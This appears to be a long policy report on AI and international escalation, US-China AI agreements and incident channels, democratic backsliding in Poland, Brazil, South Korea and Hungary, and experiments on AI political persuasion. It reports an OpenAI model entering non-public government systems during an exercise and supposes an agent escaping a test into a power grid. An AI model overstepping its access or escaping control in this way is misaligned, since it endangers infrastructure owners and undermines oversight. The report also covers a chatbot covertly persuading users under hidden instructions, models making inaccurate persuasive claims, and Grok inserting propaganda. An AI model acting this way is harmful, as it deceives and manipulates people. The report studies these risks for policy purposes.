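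The simulations show that an AI adviser's advice can change greatly with the model, the instructions and the deadline, so a government should test a system under the conditions in which it would use it. They don't show that AI advisers are bound to be warlike. An AI adviser might also help if officials asked it to argue against their plan or to list innocent explanations for a rival's behaviour, but researchers have much less evidence on this use than on models playing the role of leaders.

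### When a machine's purpose is unclear

A government that detects an intrusion usually assumes that someone ordered it, which is less safe to assume when AI agents can break into systems on their own. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. China might suspect one if an American company's agent entered one of its military networks during a stand-off over Taiwan.

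Two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts published proposals on AI and escalation in September. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warned that defensive systems could also start a conflict. If one country's AI automatically responds to suspicious activity, the other may see the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened, AsiaOne reports.

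Uncrewed systems can also make restraint easier because fewer people die when they are attacked. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike but cancelled it, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In war games that Erik Lin-Greenberg described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players also responded less forcefully when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. But a government that expects a mild response may send drones on riskier missions, which would lead to more incidents.

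If an AI system may have malfunctioned, leaders have an excuse to step back from escalation. An attacker can use the same excuse, so a victim needs some way to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

### Fear of a decisive lead

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. If leaders believe this, a rival's progress in AI creates a commitment problem like the one in 1914, because no one could enforce the rival's promise not to exploit its lead.

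In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that any state trying to gain sole control of it would provoke such sabotage. A rival could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then attack the power supply and cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb them. If every leading state knew this, none would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. To make MAIM safer, they recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how each side would respond to a dangerous project.

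Suppose a government thinks a rival's AI project has a 30% chance of giving the rival a decisive advantage, which the government counts as a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 30. Sabotage has a 20% chance of starting a war, also counted as a loss of 100, and if there is no war, it halves the project's chance of success to 15%. The expected loss from sabotage is 32 (20 + 0.8 × 15), so waiting is slightly better and a threat to sabotage the project is not very credible. If sabotage were certain to end the project, the expected loss from it would fall to 20 and the threat would be credible.

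One objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that sabotage may only delay an AI project. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged, and an AI developer can keep copies of its models and move the work elsewhere. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, also doubt that the threat of sabotage would produce stability and warn that attacks on AI projects could lead to a wider war.

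Another objection is that spies can count missile silos more easily than they can judge how close a company is to superintelligence. In the example, if the government wrongly believes that the rival's chance of success is 60%, the expected loss appears to be 60 from waiting and only 44 from sabotage (20 + 0.8 × 30). The government would therefore attack even though sabotage is unlikely to stop the project. Fear of sabotage could also lead developers to hide their work, which would make such mistakes more likely.

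Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A company may hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a data centre that a rival could wreck, and an unrestrained race may be more dangerous than MAIM. But MAIM is much more convincing as a warning about how a frightened government might behave than as a plan for stability. The plan depends on accurate intelligence and restraint, and both tend to fail in this kind of crisis.

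AI could ease this fear by helping inspectors check what rivals were building. The fear could also ease if several countries stayed close enough in capability that none expected to dominate. More accurate assessments of military strength might also discourage a government from starting a war it would lose.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this the first such agreement between the two countries and notes that China had resisted a public declaration.

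The statement is valuable because it rules out the most extreme use of AI, but it provides no way to verify compliance and leaves out many other uses, such as AI in warning systems or in advice to the person who decides. An officer who approved every recommendation without checking it would arguably comply. Jiang therefore wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words for very different practices.

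American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi said AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could work together to prevent its misuse.

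The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical. The American one calls AI "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one promises it "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Lonergan classes the arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not limit either country's AI and include no enforcement or verification.

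It is not clear whether the November session took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two presidents met there for an hour on 19 November. But as of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI talks, and a week later a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the talks should cover next, still described them as planned for November. By 5 December neither government appears to have announced that the talks had taken place.

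Bessent said after the meeting that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The scope is uncertain, because in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) he refers once to "any military decisions" and once only to "major" military actions. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without a joint text, each country can interpret the agreement in its own way.

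On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force countries to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

### What the incident channel would need

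Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's control system. The American company would probably know first, so it would need a duty to tell the US government at once. An American official would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to China. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, argues that the two countries must first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.

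The deadline would have to be a few hours at most, because the AI-driven attacks in autumn 2026 moved so quickly. A first message could give only the time, the affected system and confirmation that an investigation had begun, with details to follow.

A crisis channel between the United States and China would also depend on Chinese officials answering it. They refused American calls on an existing military hotline in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership settles on a response, "which may take days if not longer", AsiaOne reports. Both sides would therefore need staff on duty day and night, with standing permission to acknowledge messages and ask technical questions before their leaders agree on a position.

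China would need a reason to believe a US message that an AI agent had malfunctioned, since a deliberate attacker could say the same. The United States could shut the agent down and hand over the agent's records and the addresses of the servers it had used. Suppose China thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that the United States would provide matching evidence within an hour in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. If the evidence arrives in that time, China's estimate of the chance of an accident should rise from 50% to 90%.

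Such evidence might reveal how an American model works or which weaknesses it found, so both governments would be tempted to withhold it. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. The two countries could also rehearse without exposing real secrets, using invented incidents to test whether messages reach the right people.

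## How democracies erode and what has halted the erosion

Military coups ended most of the democracies that failed during the Cold War. Since then, elected leaders have done more of the damage. Some of these leaders later lost an election or failed in an attempt to seize more power, as in Poland, Brazil, South Korea and Hungary. These countries stopped them in different ways and were left with different amounts of damage to repair.

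### How an elected government does it

A government that wants to escape checks on its power often starts with the courts, because judges can block what it does next. It may add seats to the constitutional court, lower judges' retirement age or change who appoints them. It then puts supporters in charge of public broadcasting and moves state advertising to friendly newspapers. It appoints loyalists to replace the civil servants who run elections, audit spending and prosecute corruption. Finally, it changes the electoral rules so that it can lose votes and still keep its majority. Parliament may pass each of these laws properly, and many have a precedent in some healthy democracy. The harm comes from combining them, as when a biased electoral map matters much more because no independent court can hear a complaint about it.

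The political scientist Nancy Bermeo distinguished six types of backsliding in 2016. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended military coups, "executive coups" in which an elected leader suspends the constitution, and blatant fraud on election day. The other three had persisted or spread. In a "promissory" coup, officers remove an elected government and promise a new election. In "executive aggrandisement", elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power. In strategic manipulation, they tilt an election long before polling day, for example by keeping opponents off the air.

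Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, in *How Democracies Die* (2018), stress the unwritten rules that restrain leaders, such as accepting rivals as legitimate and not using their legal powers to the full. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, who compared 16 countries in *Backsliding* (2021), argue that polarisation helps a would-be autocrat win office, and control of the legislature then lets that leader dismantle other checks. Because each step is small, opponents disagree about when to resist.

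Democracies usually erode much more slowly than they fall to coups. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that eroding countries have typically taken about a decade to fall as far as the United States did in 2025, when its liberal democracy score dropped by 24%. Since 2000, only six countries have fallen further in a single year, five after military coups and one, Tunisia, after its president seized power. The American decline came mainly from weaker checks on the president and weaker civil liberties. Ratings of its elections barely changed, but they were still based on the 2024 vote.

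### How researchers measure erosion

The American score comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 experts. The experts answer narrow questions about a country, such as how much its government censors the media, and a statistical model adjusts for those who are unusually strict or unreliable. V-Dem combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, civil liberties, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the government.

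V-Dem records an episode of decline when a country's score for electoral democracy starts falling by at least 0.01 a year and the total fall reaches about 0.1. A country that loses 0.02 a year enters the count only after five years, and V-Dem then backdates the start. Waiting for the full fall avoids false alarms, but the latest count may be too low as a result.

By that count, 44 countries were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic. The 44 include dictatorships that became harsher, so not all of them are eroding democracies. Among the 44 countries, 32 had increased media censorship, 30 had increased repression of civic groups, and roughly half had undermined elections or checks and balances. Nord and colleagues also found that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies.

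The size of the global decline in democracy depends on how countries are weighted. If all countries are weighted equally, the average level of democracy has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, back to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak, back to its 1978 level, largely because some very populous countries have become less democratic.

### Is the decline in the world or in the experts?

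In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng questioned whether the world was becoming less democratic. They suspected that years of gloomy news had led experts to rate countries more harshly, so they looked for evidence that depends less on judgement. They reasoned that if leaders were successfully rigging the system, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections, but they had been losing at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s. Term limits applied in 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, and leaders tried to evade them in 60, with no clear trend. Governments were jailing more journalists, though killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng accepted that countries such as Hungary had become less democratic, but thought that anyone claiming a global decline needed better evidence.

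V-Dem researchers replied that modern autocrats avoid the actions that are easy to count. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, also pointed out that several of Little and Meng's measures don't distinguish good democracies from mediocre ones. On one seven-point scale of competition, the lowest five points all describe legislatures in which the opposition won no seats.

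Knutsen and colleagues found that from 2012 to 2022 V-Dem's electoral democracy scores clearly declined in 32 countries, improved in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. If general pessimism among experts were driving the scores, most countries' scores should have fallen together. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their earlier ratings, and those who did weren't consistently more negative. But V-Dem's statistical model does not directly correct for a shift that affects all of a country's experts at once.

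In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion more directly with an experiment. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and prompted about half of them to think about the global trend before judging their own country. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), the prompted experts rated their country's democratic trend at 0.31 on average and the others at 0.35. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the same prompt did make experts more pessimistic about local restaurants. The democracy result is reassuring about the experts' judgement, but one survey question is a much weaker influence than ten years of news coverage.

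*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reached an intermediate position. It used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices and found a smaller decline, starting later, than some of those indices show. The two sides disagree less than their main claims suggest, because Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, agree with their critics that some democracies are eroding or have broken down. There is strong evidence of serious erosion in particular countries, but weaker evidence that the average country has become much less democratic.

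Hungary shows the limits of both methods. V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since 2018, yet its government lost power in an election in 2026. A researcher relying only on the label might have thought that defeat impossible, but the election result alone doesn't show how unequal the competition had been.

### Preventing erosion and surviving it

A democracy can avoid erosion, or it can start to erode and recover before becoming an autocracy. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) studied these two stages separately in *How democracies prevail*, using V-Dem data from 1900 to 2019.

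A democracy is unlikely to start eroding in any given year. The study found 96 episodes of erosion in 64 democracies, and 59 of those episodes began after 1992. Its figures put a democracy's chance of starting to erode at about 1.7% a year until 1992 and 2.7% a year afterwards. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one episode would be 29% at the earlier rate and 42% at the later one, if each rate stayed constant.

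Once erosion had started, democracy usually broke down. Of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019, only 19 (23%) stopped before that point. The factors associated with success also differed between the stages.

| Factor | Goes with avoiding erosion | Goes with surviving erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that can restrain the government | Yes | Yes |
| Long experience of democracy | Yes | Yes |
| Higher income per person | Yes, weakly | No clear link |
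| Democratic neighbours | No clear link | Yes, weakly |
| A legislature that oversees the government | No clear link | No clear link |

The weak associations are not statistically significant by the usual standard, and none of the results proves a cause. Strong courts may save a democracy, or they may have stayed strong because the leader never attacked them very hard. Boese and colleagues reduced this problem by using each court's rating from the year before, but that can't remove it when an attack takes a decade.

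Countries can also recover after democracy breaks down. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), by another group of V-Dem researchers, found that about half of all episodes of decline since 1900 had turned into recoveries, as had nearly three-quarters of those in the past 30 years. This count is more encouraging partly because it includes countries that recovered after a breakdown. Recovery can be brief. Zambia regained its status as a democracy by 2022, after the opposition won an election, but the new government then restricted the media, and V-Dem moved the country back to borderline autocracy in 2025.

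### Poland: winning the election was the easier part

Poland's Law and Justice party took office in 2015 with 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, enough to pass ordinary laws but not to change the constitution. The party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own appointees, gave politicians control over the body that nominates judges, and turned public television into a pro-government broadcaster. The European Union withheld billions of euros in response.

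About 74% of voters turned out for Poland's parliamentary election in October 2023. Law and Justice still came first, but three opposition groups together won 248 seats and formed a government under Donald Tusk. They had run separately and agreed to govern together, so voters who disliked Law and Justice could choose among quite different alternatives.

The new government could not simply repeal its predecessor's changes, because a Polish president can veto laws and overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if every member is present. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked important reforms, and in 2025 voters elected Karol Nawrocki, whom the party also backed, to succeed him. The courts were a harder problem because more than 2,000 judges owed their posts or promotions to the altered nominating body. Removing them all would have violated the principle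 that governments don't dismiss judges, but keeping them would have meant accepting the earlier violation. Nord and colleagues report that Poland has gained 0.228 on the Liberal Democracy Index since 2022, although its score at the end of 2025 was still below its 2015 level.

### Brazil: courts, commanders and a quick count

President Jair Bolsonaro spent much of 2021 and 2022 claiming, without evidence, that Brazil's voting machines were open to fraud. When Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the October 2022 election by less than two percentage points, the electoral court announced the result the same evening, and the speaker of the lower house, a Bolsonaro ally, accepted it within hours. The heads of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to support a plan to keep Bolsonaro in office. On 8 January 2023 thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court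 and the presidential palace, but the armed forces did not join them.

The courts then punished the leader as well as the crowd. The electoral court barred former president Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. Critics object that the Supreme Court gained too much power in the process. One justice, Alexandre de Moraes, oversaw investigations, ordered social media accounts to close and ruled on the resulting cases. The objection is reasonable even if the court was right about the plot, because a future court could use the same powers against a legitimate opposition. In March 2026, Nord and colleagues still described Brazilian society as deeply polarised.

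### South Korea: six hours of martial law

South Korea faced an attempt to seize power in a single night, the kind that Bermeo calls an executive coup. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Citizens gathered outside, staff barricaded the doors and some legislators climbed the fence. By about 1 a.m. 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, and all of them, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

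The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, and voters elected the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, in June. The speed of the attempt helped defeat it. Everyone could see what had happened, the law gave a clear remedy, and many soldiers were reluctant to use force. If the troops had sealed the Assembly building an hour earlier, members might not have been able to vote.

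### Hungary: defeat after 16 years

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had much more power to protect itself because its two-thirds majority let it rewrite the constitution. In 2014 it again won two-thirds of the seats, with only about 45% of the party-list vote. By the end of 2025 Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index had fallen by 0.451, more than that of any other country where a decline of this kind was still under way.

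Six Hungarian opposition parties joined forces in 2022 and still lost heavily. Péter Magyar, the challenger who succeeded, came from Fidesz circles and publicly broke with them in 2024, after the president pardoned a man convicted in a child-abuse case. Magyar could appeal to conservatives who would never have voted for the old opposition. Inflation had also exceeded 25% in early 2023, and the EU was withholding money. On 12 April 2026 Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats, as n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports. The electoral rules favour the largest party, so they had protected Fidesz for years but helped Tisza once it was ahead.

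Magyar's two-thirds majority avoids the deadlock that slowed Poland, but it also removes a restraint on his government. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years, including past service, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). In July it set age limits for constitutional judges and made it possible to remove President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally. Kurier's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn* (2026) reports that Magyar threatened Sulyok with impeachment if he refused to sign the amendment.

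*Magyar continues 'Operation Purgatory' purges with amendment to oust president* (Nerozzi, 2026) describes these changes as purges. They do resemble Orbán's methods. In 2011 Fidesz cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, and the EU's highest court ruled the next year that this was unlawful age discrimination. Defenders of the new government can argue that officials chosen by Orbán would otherwise block reforms that voters clearly supported. A reasonable test is whether the new rules will also restrain Magyar. A general limit on prime ministers' terms will restrain him, but the power to remove a president who obstructs the government will not, unless an independent body has to approve the removal.

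### Which explanations hold up

*Towards a unified approach to research on democratic backsliding* reviewed more than 100 recent articles and papers and found little consensus on why democracies erode. It attributes this largely to inconsistent ideas of what to measure.

Polarisation best explains why voters tolerate erosion. Suppose a voter values a win for their party at 5 points and counts a serious attack on the courts as a loss of 8. They will abandon the party if it attacks the courts. But if hatred of the other side raises the value of winning to 12, they will stay loyal, even though they care about the courts as much as before. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found similar tolerance when they asked Americans to choose between fictional candidates. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost only about a tenth of their votes on average. But polarisation can't explain why some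 countries recover, because all four of these countries were deeply divided when they did.

Economic grievance explains some cases of democratic erosion better than others. Hungary needed an international rescue loan in 2008, two years before Orbán's victory, but Poland's economy had been growing for more than two decades when Law and Justice won. Inequality may matter more than slow growth. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) found that democracy was more likely to erode in more unequal countries, even among rich democracies. Bad economic times can also weaken a leader who is eroding democracy, as they probably did in Hungary.

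Weak parties can help an outsider to win, because no established organisation can keep an extremist off the ballot. Levitsky and Ziblatt consider this gatekeeping one of democracy's main defences. But Bolsonaro's weak party ties left him without a reliable majority in Congress, while Orbán's disciplined party passed whatever he wanted. Across the four countries, the damage was greatest where the leader controlled two-thirds of parliament and smallest in South Korea, where the opposition had a majority. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern supports Haggard and Kaufman's emphasis on legislative control. It may also explain why Boese and colleagues found no clear benefit from legislatures in general, since a parliament restrains a leader only if enough of its members want to.

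Leaders' choices explain much of the rest. Larry Bartels, in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), found that European public opinion had changed too little to account for the erosion in Hungary and Poland. Voters had mostly elected ordinary-looking conservative parties, which then used their power in ways they had not promised. Other people's choices mattered too, including those of the Brazilian commanders and the 18 members of Yoon's party.

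### How much communication technology explains

Mobile internet seems to weaken governments. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) compared regions in 116 countries as fast mobile networks reached them. Approval of the government fell, particularly where traditional media were censored but the internet was not. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes and populist opponents gained them. Mobile internet can help a would-be autocrat win office, but it can also expose corruption and help remove an autocrat.

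Technology is less convincing as the main cause of polarisation. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured hostility between parties' supporters in 12 rich democracies over four decades. Hostility rose in some and fell in others, although internet use grew in all of them. Nearly every democracy uses the internet, so it can't by itself explain why democracy eroded so much further in Hungary than in most of its neighbours.

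Control of the media explains more of that difference. In 2018 owners friendly to Fidesz handed more than 400 Hungarian news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. Magyar got around these outlets online, becoming widely known in February 2024 through a long interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel.

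## How AI affects elections, persuasion and trust in evidence

A political message changes an election result only if someone produces it, voters notice it, some of them change their minds, and enough of those vote differently. AI has made messages very cheap to produce and unusually persuasive when delivered in conversation. It has done much less to get voters' attention or weaken their loyalties, which helps explain why the large effects seen in experiments have been hard to find in elections.

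### From message to vote

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording for a political consultant said it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Biden won the primary easily, and federal regulators fined the consultant $6 million.

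Even when messages are cheap to produce, a campaign still has to buy airtime or get people to share them. Many voters who follow politics closely already have a party, and many of the rest avoid political news. A realistic estimate, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

Suppose a million people will vote, and a conversation with a campaign's chatbot would make one in five of them change sides. If 1% of voters have that conversation, 2,000 change sides. If a third of the effect lasts until election day, only about 670 votes change, or 0.07% of the total. Reaching ten times as many voters would multiply that figure by ten, while convincing every voter the chatbot talks to would multiply it by only five.

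### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the persuasive conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. Conversations were more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

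The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore can't stop a determined campaign from using persuasive AI.

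*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from tailoring, but it found no clear benefit from conversation either. The British experiments are stronger evidence on conversation because they were much larger.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts and evidence, and 78% when they gave it other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

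AI chatbots change voters' views of candidates less than their views of policies. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat before the 2024 election with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that support for the candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Effects also reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because party loyalty gave voters less guidance.

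In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas people who see political messages online do not always know this.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, thinks effects of this size could sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. But a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale changes votes mainly among people near the middle. A Trump supporter whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

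### Experts, actions and memory

AI now persuades better than skilled people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person.

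This advantage seems to come mainly from making more claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed-down version. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Much of the loss probably comes early, since in the 2025 experiments only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations held shortly before the vote.

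Elections depend on turnout as well as opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A persuasive conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures increased mainly among those who did. AI may therefore be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents, though signing an online petition takes much less effort than voting.

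### Using AI to correct false beliefs

AI's ability to persuade can also make people better informed. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

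Later trials support the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that, across nine of them, AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This is a moderate effect relative to how widely people's answers are spread, which is what a standard deviation measures. But other experiments show that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The outcome depends on what the people running the AI want and whether believers choose to talk to it.

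### Persuasion in ordinary use

Almost all of these studies paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

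The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The table shows the main results on a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues used a five-point scale, so their figures have been converted.

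| Experiment | Subject | Effect in points | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Trump or Harris | 2–3 | About a third remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | 9.4 | 36–42% remained after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 12.9 | 1.9 points remained after 5–10 months |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | Basic income | About 12 | Not measured |
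| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Basic income | About 1 | Measured at the end |

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. When the subject did come up, the chatbot usually spent only a sentence or two on it. Forgetting also explains part of the gap between the hidden campaign and the open conversation, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had talked about a related topic in the last day, the hidden campaign's effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still well below that of the open conversation.

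A company that pushed harder would risk discovery. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, and users quickly noticed. Participants found even the restrained chatbot in the experiment slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found, in conversations about economic misconceptions, that suspecting a chatbot of political bias can also make it less persuasive.

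The experiment makes a secret campaign by an AI company look less dangerous than the earlier studies suggested, but it doesn't rule one out. It covered one issue, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train its model to persuade. The number of political conversations with chatbots may also grow, though in late September 2026 only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting.

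### The forecasts for 2024 and what happened

Many experts expected widespread AI-made deception in 2024, when countries with about half the world's people held elections. In a World Economic Forum survey published that January, about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, partly because of AI.

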